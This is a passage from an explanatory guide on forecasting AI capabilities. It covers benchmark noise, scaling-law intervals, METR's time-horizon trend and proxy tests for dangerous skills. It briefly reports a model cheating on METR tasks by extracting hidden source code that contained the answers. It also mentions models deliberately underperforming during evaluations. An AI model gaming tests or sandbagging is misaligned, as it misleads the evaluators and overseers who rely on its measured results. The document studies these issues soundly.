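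Adding questions to a benchmark does not remove training noise. Heineman and colleagues used an AI model to generate a benchmark of about 30,000 questions, and scores on it varied more between checkpoints than scores on a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a science test. Changing the measure often helped more. When they replaced the pass rate on MBPP, a programming benchmark, with a continuous measure of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, the ratio of the gap between models to the noise rose from 2.0 to 41.8 for 1-billion-parameter models.

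Training noise also limits forecasts. Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of OLMo 2 13B from smaller models. Their errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the 13B model's scores varied more across its last checkpoints (R = 0.65 across 30 benchmarks). They suggest that a prediction error smaller than this variation must be partly luck. Averaging the last checkpoints of the smaller models reduced the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. With the continuous measure, the error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval.

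Whether training noise counts as measurement error depends on the forecast. Two checkpoints have different weights, so one may really be slightly better. If the forecast concerns a released model, the only error comes from the random choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. If it concerns what a given size, dataset and computing budget will produce, nobody knows the effect of the random seed in advance, so differences between seeds are part of the variation those three factors don't explain.

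### Repeat, estimate and subtract

To separate error from real differences, evaluators have to measure the same thing more than once. What they learn depends on what they repeat.

| What evaluators repeat | What the differences show |
|---|---|
| The same questions with the same model | Luck in the answers |
| New questions with the same model | Luck in the questions and answers |
| The same questions with successive late checkpoints | Luck in the answers and changes late in training |
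| The same questions after training again with a new seed | Luck in the answers and in training |

Suppose each model takes the expensive trial twice, with a fresh set of tasks each time. Its ability does not change, so any difference between its two scores is error. The variance of the difference between two independent scores is twice the variance of one, which gives

error variance = average of (first score − second score)² / 2

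In the invented example, the average squared difference would be about 50, so the error variance of one trial score would be about 25. Evaluators who can run only one trial can split its tasks into two random halves and divide the average squared difference between the half scores by 4. Related tasks, such as those from the same code project, must stay in the same half, or the halves will agree too closely and the error will look smaller than it is.

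The next step is to subtract the error variance from the total variance. The scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 8 points, so the total variance is 64. For a model that solves half the tasks, a trial of 100 independent tasks has an error variance of 25, which matches the estimate from repeated trials.

Error in the cheap test adds less to the variance of the trial scores. If the average test score is also near 50%, a test of 280 questions has an error variance of about 9. The observed test scores have a variance of 100, so about 91 reflects real differences in what the test measures. Given a model's observed test score, its true score (the score it would get with unlimited questions) has a variance of 91 × 9/100, or about 8. If the trial score rises by 0.8 points for each point of true test score, this uncertainty adds 0.8² × 8, or about 5, to the variance of the trial scores.

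| Source of scatter | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the 100-task trial | 25 | 5.0 points |
| Error in the cheap test | about 5 | 2.3 points |
| Left over | about 34 | 5.8 points |
| Total | 64 | 8.0 points |

Error in the two tests accounts for about 47% of the variance, but removing all of it would reduce the standard deviation only from 8.0 to 5.8 points, because variances add up and standard deviations don't.

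The split allows a narrower range for a new model's underlying success rate, which is what it would achieve on an unlimited number of such tasks. For a model with the average test score, the 95% range for its next trial score was ±16.9 points. The underlying rate does not include luck in the trial, so the remaining variance is 5 from the cheap test, 34 from the part left over and 2.6 from error in the line. That gives a standard deviation of 6.4 points and a 95% range of ±13.3 points.

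A company that plans to use the model for thousands of such tasks needs the narrower range, while someone who wants to predict the result of the next 100-task trial needs the wider one. Mixing them up would also spoil a check of the forecast, because only about 88% of trial scores would fall within the ±13.3 range even if the forecast was sound.

The subtraction assumes that each model gets its own random draw of questions and tasks. If all the models attempted the same 100 tasks, they would share part of the sampling error. The shared part would shift the line without scattering the models around it, so subtracting the full 25 would remove too much. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, about half of that variance is shared, so the right amount to subtract would be about 12.5. Halving the amount subtracted for the cheap test as well would leave about 49 instead of 34.

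Even with the right error variance, 25 models give only a rough estimate of the real differences. If the scatter is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for its true variance runs from 39 to 126. Subtracting 30 for error in the two tests leaves a variance of about 9 to 96 for the real differences, or a standard deviation of 3 to 10 points. When the real differences are small, this subtraction can give a negative result, and the sensible conclusion is then that the differences cannot be distinguished from zero with these data.

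### How error in the test flattens the line

Error in the trial scores adds scatter but does not change the slope of the fitted line on average. Error in the proxy test scores makes the line flatter, because those scores are on the horizontal axis. Very high test scores are more often above the model's true score than below it, so these models' true scores are on average closer to the mean, and their trial scores are lower than their test scores suggest. The reverse is true of models with very low test scores.

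The size of the effect depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences:

fitted slope = true slope × reliability

In the example, the reliability is 91/100, or 0.91, so a true slope of 0.8 becomes a fitted slope of 0.73. For a model that scores 30 points above average on the test, the best estimate of its true score is about 27 points above average. Multiplying 27 by the true slope or 30 by the fitted slope gives the same prediction, about 22 points above the average trial score.

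The flattened line is therefore the right one for predicting a new model from the same test, if the model comes from a similar population. It gives the wrong answer if the new model takes a much longer version of the test, because a score 30 points above average would then be almost entirely real, and the best prediction would be 24 points above the average trial score. The true slope also applies to questions about ability itself, such as how much more real work a model can do when its ability on the test rises by 10 points.

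Reliability depends on the models as well as the test. Suppose a forecaster keeps only the leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance from real differences falls to 25 while the error variance stays at 9, so the reliability is 0.74 and the fitted slope is 0.59. The forecaster might conclude that the test no longer predicts real work, although the true relation has not changed.

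If evaluators know the reliability, they can divide the fitted slope by it to recover the true slope. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) instead adds extra error to the proxy, records how the slope changes, and extends that pattern back to zero error. Both corrections need a good estimate of the error variance. If related questions make the error larger than the formula implies, the corrected slope will still be too flat.

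### Families, skills and scatter in one model

The invented example uses one predictor and one line. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model that covers many benchmarks and families of language models. They fitted it to scores from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard for 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Models in a family share an architecture and training method but usually come in several sizes. Versions with extra training to follow instructions count as a separate family.

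A latent variable is a quantity that researchers infer from data because they can't observe it directly. In this model, each language model has a latent ability θ for each of four skills:

θ = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

Here s is the number of parameters and t is the amount of training text. The family effect, α, is the same for every model in a family, and a family with a high α gets more ability from the same resources. The β values apply to all families. Mathematical ability was more strongly associated with the amount of training text, and common-sense reasoning with the number of parameters.

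The abilities then determine the expected score μ on each benchmark:

μ = γ + (1 − γ) σ(λ·θ + b)

Here σ is the logistic curve, γ is the score from random guessing, λ sets how much each skill matters for the benchmark, and b sets how easy the benchmark is. The observed score follows a beta distribution around μ, which suits scores because both stay between 0% and 100%. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where φ is estimated for each benchmark. A large φ means scores stay close to the curve.

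Cai and colleagues use simulation to turn this into a prediction interval. To predict how a large, untested model from a known family will score on one benchmark, they take the following steps:

1. Draw values for the parameters, such as β and φ, from a normal distribution centred on the estimates.
2. Draw a family effect from the values that are plausible given the scores of the family's smaller models.
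3. Calculate the expected score of the new model from these draws, its size and its training data.
4. Draw a score from the beta distribution around that expected score.
5. Repeat many times, then discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the drawn scores to get a 95% interval.

The draws of the parameters and the family effect account for estimation error in the interval. The draw from the beta distribution adds the scatter of individual scores, as the 1 does in the prediction interval formula for a straight-line fit.

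The researchers held back models such as Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, kept smaller versions in the data, and predicted the scores of the models they had held back. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual scores. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, were much wider. Scores on these two benchmarks did not rise steadily with model size.

In an appendix, Cai and colleagues tested which part of the calculation makes the intervals wide. They fixed the parameters and the family effect at their average values, so only the draw from the beta distribution varied. The intervals stayed nearly as wide as before. Most of the width therefore came from what they call intrinsic uncertainty, and little came from estimation error.

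To narrow the intervals, the researchers let φ depend on a model's size and training data instead of using one value per benchmark. Some intervals became narrower and others wider, but the change does not make the scores less variable. A single φ assigns every model the benchmark's average scatter, adjusted only for the model's expected score. Letting φ vary can produce narrow intervals for the kinds of model whose scores stay close to the curve and wide ones for the rest.

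The word "intrinsic" is too strong, because the beta distribution describes observed scores. Their scatter includes luck in the questions and answers, real differences between models, and any misfit of the curve. If the scatter came only from luck in n independent questions, the variance would be μ(1 − μ)/n, so 1 + φ would equal n. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions but 1 + φ is 100. At a score of 50%, the total variance is 25 squared percentage points, of which luck in the questions and answers explains at most 5. Other sources must account for at least 20, which is a standard deviation of at least about 4.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues suggest modelling the answers to individual questions in future work, which would help separate these sources.

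The equation for θ also has no term for an individual model. Two models in the same family with the same size and amount of training text get the same abilities, so any real difference between them ends up in the beta scatter. The statistical model treats this scatter as independent between benchmarks. But a model that had a good training run may do better on several benchmarks at once, and an interval for its average score over those benchmarks would then be too narrow.

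The comparison may also understate the share of estimation error, because some confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should. In simulations with known true values, the 95% intervals for β worked well, with coverage of at least 91%, but coverage was less reliable for other parameters. In one simulation with 200 families and ten benchmarks, the interval for one benchmark's b had only 53% coverage. This probably does not overturn the finding about interval width.

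Another result from Cai and colleagues shows that the remaining variation depends strongly on which predictors are used. A formula that used only training computation missed the scores of held-out models by 14.2 points on average, while one that also gave each family its own starting level missed by 4.8 points. Much of the apparently unexplained scatter between models with the same computing budget was therefore a difference between families. The latent-variable model missed by 7.1 points, more than the formula with family starting levels, so its advantage lies in the intervals and separate skills it provides.

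### When the parts cannot be separated

If each model has one training run and one overall score, the scores alone cannot show how much of the scatter is error. In the invented example, they determine only the total variance of 64. That total could be 25 from error in the trial, 5 from error in the cheap test and 34 from real differences between models, or it could equally be 50, 5 and 9. Telling these apart requires other evidence, such as repeated trials, results on individual tasks, or good reasons to think the tasks are independent. If the trial's tasks came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.25 within each group, the trial's error variance would be 50, and the real differences would have a standard deviation of only 3 points.

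Researchers can use results on individual tasks to estimate how much chance in testing affects a model's score, but not how much chance in training does. If one developer's model beats another's, the reason may be a better training method or a luckier random seed. With only one training run of each method, researchers cannot tell which, however many tasks the models attempt.

The variance left after subtracting measurement error also includes any misfit of the curve. Suppose the true relation between test and trial scores bends, and a straight line misses it by 3 points on a typical model. This misfit accounts for 9 of the remaining variance of 34, leaving 25 for real differences between models, a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 5.8. Using different scaffolds or resource limits for different models would also add to the remaining variance.

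Plotting the errors against the test score can help show whether a straight line fits the data. Real differences between models put some above the line and some below it at every score, whereas a bend in the relationship leaves a pattern, such as trial scores that are mostly below the line at both ends and above it in the middle. A 3-point bend is easy to miss with 25 models and 8 points of scatter. It does little harm within the range of the data, because the estimated scatter already includes it, but that scatter doesn't show how large the error could be beyond that range.

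## Extrapolating a trend to a date: METR's time horizon

Forecasters extend the trend in METR's prominent chart of time horizons to predict when AI models will complete month-long tasks, and a trend line of the wrong shape can shift the predicted date by years. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

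### From attempts to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and achieving a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

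METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean averages times on a logarithmic scale, so one very slow attempt affects it less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid human time for 29% of tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

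Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and σ is the logistic function. The fit chooses two numbers for each model, the 50% horizon h and the slope β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each task has a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single tasks. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

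horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1, it would be 3 hours. The 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the slope. The fit has no separate parameter for the top of the curve, so a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as METR pointed out in a January 2026 note.

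A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The interval around one horizon

Kwa and colleagues calculate the interval with a bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the existing data. For one model, the steps are:

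1. Draw as many task families as the suite contains, at random and with replacement, so that some families appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each drawn task, draw from the model's attempts in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve and record the horizon.
5. Repeat thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

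Drawing whole families of tasks accounts for the correlation between related tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The estimate from an earlier version of the task suite was 289 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in METR's January note that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

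The bootstrap treats the suite as a random sample of the tasks that matter, but METR did not draw it at random. The suite's developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, and they need tasks that software can grade. If this selection inflates models' scores, it inflates them in every resample too, and the interval does not account for that bias.

### From horizons to a date

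Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They extended the line to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

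The interval for the doubling time is much narrower than the intervals for individual models' time horizons because all the models attempt the same tasks. If those tasks were unusually easy, the whole trend line would be higher but no steeper, so Kwa and colleagues trust its slope more than any single model's horizon.

Both kinds of error affect the forecast date, though differently. The time until models reach a horizon H is

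wait = D × log₂(H/h)

where D is the doubling time and h is today's horizon. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. If the true horizon today is only 6 hours, the wait grows by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time itself applies to all 3.8 doublings, and the further away the target, the more it matters.

The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR published three values in January 2026, using horizons from its previous suite for the earliest models. The dates in the table are extrapolated from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart.

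| Models used for the line | Doubling time | One-month horizon arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Early 2027 |

The 95% interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and both of the other doubling times fall outside it. The interval covers uncertainty in the slope for a given starting year, but not uncertainty about which year to choose. A more recent start captures any speed-up but leaves fewer models, so chance affects the slope more.

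The bootstrap also resamples tasks but keeps the same models. It therefore doesn't account for chance in which models developers released, and the shaded band on the chart is not a prediction interval for the next model. OpenAI's o3, for example, was well above the long-run line (p = 0.006).

### Errors outside the interval

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then published a note on other choices that could change the results.

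| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in each direction | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | No |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Partly, as a change in task selection |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0% to 60% possible | No |

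The interval also accounts for luck in the model's attempts. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty and found that reasonable alternative choices for the other sources generally give results within the existing intervals. But most of these alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so their effects do not cancel out as random errors would.

#### The shape of the curve

METR's logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but models occasionally fail them. These failures have a large effect on the fit because the penalty for a failure grows as its predicted probability falls. A failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 adds three times the penalty of one with a probability of 1 in 10. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, so the failures flatten the whole curve, lengthening the 50% horizon and shortening the 80% one.

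METR demonstrated this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

Long tasks do little to correct the problem because the suite has none longer than 30 hours. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve still predicts 37% success at 30 hours, so much of its decline is at task lengths for which there is no data.

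METR tried eleven alternative methods, including a single slope for all models, a success rate capped at 99.5% and a simple moving average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the model's results on it. The single slope did best, but several other curves did almost as well, so METR can't tell from these data which shape is right.

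Nguyen and Fithian kept the single slope but allowed a nonlinear relation between human time and difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI models barely rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons could rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes without a matching gain in ability, which is a reason for caution about trends fitted mainly to models in that range. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the single-slope logistic curve did. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

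#### A few influential tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. When METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in machine-learning research. The model succeeded in every attempt at one of them, while Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is good at this kind of optimisation work. The private-only result is therefore better evidence of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate than of cheating or leaked answers.

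#### Noisy human times and SIMEX

The human times also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging four independent timings would reduce the factor for timings to about 1.65. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, so most of the longest tasks have no timing.

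Because of this noise, the longest recorded task times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, just as very high test scores tend to be above a model's true score. A model that solves these tasks then gets a 50% horizon that is too long. As a simple check, METR capped every task's time at 8 hours, which reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

METR also applied SIMEX, the method that adds noise to learn what removing it would do. The first step was to measure the existing noise. On a logarithmic scale, single timings had a standard deviation of 0.78 and expert estimates had one of 1.05. METR then added random noise whose variance was λ times that of the existing noise, made 200 altered datasets at each value of λ, and fitted the horizon to every one. The next step was to fit a curve to the results:

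horizon with added noise = measured horizon × e^(kλ)

At λ = 0 the data are as METR recorded them, and at λ = 1 the noise variance is twice as large. Setting λ to −1 subtracts all the noise, so the corrected horizon is the measured horizon times e^(−k). This correction shortened Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. k is therefore about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average.

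No less noisy version of the data exists, so the last step assumes that the pattern continues, which nobody can check. METR warns against putting much weight on the result. When it added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. The correction also depends on assumptions about the form of the noise.

After the correction, the curves agreed more closely. The single-slope curve gave 7 hours 51 minutes and another alternative gave 6 hours 49 minutes. With private tasks only, the corrected logistic estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes. Multiplying the two separate reductions would have given about 4 hours 35 minutes, so the corrections overlap and a forecaster should not multiply them as if they were independent.

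Other corrections lengthen the horizon. METR uses only successful human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But an attempt abandoned after six hours is still some evidence that the task is long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An untested bias could make the trend too shallow, because METR may have underestimated the length of harder tasks if it gave them to stronger professionals.

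The horizon depends even more on whose completion times are measured. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. A one-month horizon therefore refers to a month of work by someone new to the project. It also refers to a particular kind of work, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually.

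### Several trends that fit the same data

Choosing a starting year still assumes that a straight line is the right fit for the models the forecaster has picked. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in early 2026, tests that assumption. It uses a Bayesian model to estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each task together. Difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

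The author modelled the growth of ability over time with four curves. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. With a quadratic curve, the doubling time keeps shrinking. A power law can bend either way, though the best fit was faster than exponential growth, and a saturating curve eventually levels off. All four fitted the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differ.

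| Trend | One-month horizon, mean date and 95% credible interval | 125-year horizon, mean date and 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
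| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval covers only the parameter uncertainty for one trend shape. Suppose a forecaster includes uncertainty about the shape by giving the linear and quadratic trends equal weight, and treats the intervals as roughly normal. For the one-month horizon, the average variance within the two trends is about 18 squared months. Their means are 10 months apart, so each is 5 months from the combined mean, which adds 25 squared months. The combined standard deviation is about 6.6 months, and the choice of shape accounts for about 58% of the variance.

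For the 125-year horizon, the means are 31 months apart and the combined standard deviation is about 18 months. The choice of shape now accounts for 73% of the variance. Model-form uncertainty matters more the further the forecast extends beyond the data, and the interval from any single trend omits it.

Even these figures depend on the weights, which the data barely constrain. The figures also exclude the saturating curve. If that curve gets some weight, there is no average date to report, because in some cases the horizon is never reached. A forecaster could still report the probability of reaching it by a given year.

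METR defends the exponential trend because it fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either growth by a constant number of minutes or a hyperbolic curve. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown expected from a levelling-off curve, and warns that small changes in early data can enormously shift such a curve's ceiling. In a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a METR researcher suggested that data from older models would better support a linear trend or a slightly steeper power law. When the author added those models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well. The older data also showed a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a single smooth curve fits poorly.

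METR's defence is good evidence that past growth did not follow a different kind of curve, but it does not rule out a gradual change in the doubling time. METR considers it plausible that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since a system that could do any task would have an infinite horizon. In the AI Futures timelines model, changing the assumption about that acceleration can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little evidence for choosing the value.

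### The dispute over 80% horizons

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. The claim depends on the paper's distinction between two meanings of 80% success. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding at a randomly chosen task of that length.

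Suppose that tasks of one length come in three equally common kinds, on which a model succeeds 98%, 80% and 20% of the time. The middle kind has average difficulty, so this length is the typical 80% horizon. But the average success rate is only 66%, because the hard tasks lower it more than the easy ones raise it, so the marginal 80% horizon must be shorter. If easy and hard tasks are spread equally around the average difficulty, their effects cancel out at 50% success, and the two 50% horizons are the same.

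For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the author estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published figure of about 15 minutes. The marginal figure is the relevant one for someone about to give a model a random task. On the linear trend, using it moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

METR's researchers replied in the comments that their method was already closer to the marginal version. Their curve uses every attempt at every task of a given length, so differences in difficulty among those tasks make it shallower without a separate term. METR's 80% horizon for a model the commenter took to be Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, compared with the reanalysis's typical figure of about 110 minutes and marginal figure of 5 minutes.

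A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition was correct, but the statistician's own Bayesian model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably disagreed because the reanalysis treated all human times as exact, even those that were estimates. Errors in the estimates therefore looked like real differences in difficulty and shortened the marginal horizon.

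The author conceded that METR's method does not measure the typical horizon, but still doubted that it measures the marginal one. They also acknowledged that a proper answer required modelling the human times, and that with the public data the result would depend mostly on prior assumptions. The factor of ten is therefore poorly supported. The exchange still shows that 80% horizons are much less certain than 50% ones, since three analyses of largely the same data differed by more than a factor of ten.

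### When the scoring rule matters most

Everything so far assumes that evaluators can tell success from failure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

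| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The highest estimate is more than 4.6 doublings above the lowest, while the interval under the standard rule spans only 3 doublings. At the doubling time for models since 2023, 4.6 doublings are about 20 months of progress. The 71-hour estimate also falls outside the standard rule's interval, which is calculated as if the rule were right.

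Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as success makes little sense for a forecast of useful work, because a user who wants a working program gains nothing from a model that finds the answer key. The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have succeeded without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts works only if they resemble the others, and here it left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

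METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models. That is a reasonable basis for a safety judgement, but a forecaster can't use that judgement as evidence that the trend has continued.

Two of the estimates also exceed 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls measurements with this suite unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR evaluations of skills relevant to AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more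 open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A date extrapolated from tasks that software can grade may therefore be too early for research work that depends on judgement.

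## From capability scores to harm

Time horizons and test scores measure what a model can do. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what else they need and how well their targets are defended. Capability tests don't measure these factors, so a forecast of harm has sources of error that a forecast of capability lacks.

Suppose an attack has three independent steps. An unaided attacker has a 50% chance of planning it correctly, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials and a 5% chance of completing the practical work, so the attack succeeds 0.25% of the time. A model that makes the planning perfect raises the success rate only to 0.5%, and further gains in its planning scores add nothing. A model that doubles the chance at every step raises the rate eightfold, to 2%. If the prospect of help persuades ten times as many people to try, we should expect ten times as many successes even if each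 person's chances stay the same. Defenders can reduce the number of successes, for example by using the same model to find and fix flaws in their software.

### When an easier task stands in for a dangerous one

Evaluators can't ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they give it safer proxy tasks that need some of the same skills. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true before a model's failure on such tasks counts as evidence of safety. Most importantly, success on the proxy task must be necessary for success on the dangerous one, though it need not be sufficient.

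| Forecast about | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Evaluators have considered every route to harm | An attacker, or the model itself, finds another route |
| Existing models | The dangerous task requires the skill in the proxy task | The model can do the dangerous task in an unexpected way |
| Existing models | Evaluators obtained the model's best performance | Elicitation was poor, or the model underperformed on purpose |
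| Future models | The precursor skill appears before the dangerous one | One advance produces both at once |
| Future models | The gap between the two is long enough to notice | The dangerous skill appears before the next round of tests |
| Future models | Evaluators track everything that improves models | Better data or a new training method goes uncounted |
| Future models | Evaluators can turn those inputs into accurate forecasts | They have no track record to learn from |

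Forecasts about future models also need the first three assumptions, applied to precursor skills and to new routes to harm.

These assumptions can fail by degrees. Suppose evaluators believe there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous skill. A model with the skill would fail the proxy task 10% of the time, because of poor elicitation or because it does the dangerous task in another way. A model without the skill would fail 70% of the time. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the skill is

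0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 3.4%

If a model with the skill would actually fail the proxy task half the time, the probability falls only to 15%. Adding questions to the test makes the measured score more precise, but evaluators still won't know whether that failure rate is 10% or 50%.

The dangerous skill can appear before a test detects the precursor if the gap between the two is shorter than the interval between tests. Suppose a developer tests its models each time effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows fourfold. The dangerous skill appears when effective computation has tripled since the precursor appeared. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the dangerous skill appears without warning is 1 − ln 3/ln 4, or 21%. If the gap is only a doubling, the chance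 is 50%. More frequent tests would help, unless both skills appear together. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently predict the size of this gap, or even be sure that there is one.

They consider the assumptions easier to defend when the concern is misuse by people. Evaluators can work with versions of a model that have no safety training and can retrain them for the dangerous task, so they may discover more than an attacker with ordinary access could. Evaluators lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. A model that acts on its own is a harder case, because it may be able to use abilities that no evaluator brought out.

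*Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend these assumptions, and halt development if the defence is inadequate. A forecaster can use the list without accepting that policy, by assigning a probability to each assumption and reporting how the forecast changes if that assumption is false.

### What medicine asks of a proxy

Medical researchers have long used proxies, which they call surrogate outcomes, because waiting for deaths or heart attacks makes trials slow. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with two drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Although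 the drugs had improved the proxy, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died after about ten months, more than twice the rate in the placebo group, where 26 of 743 had died.

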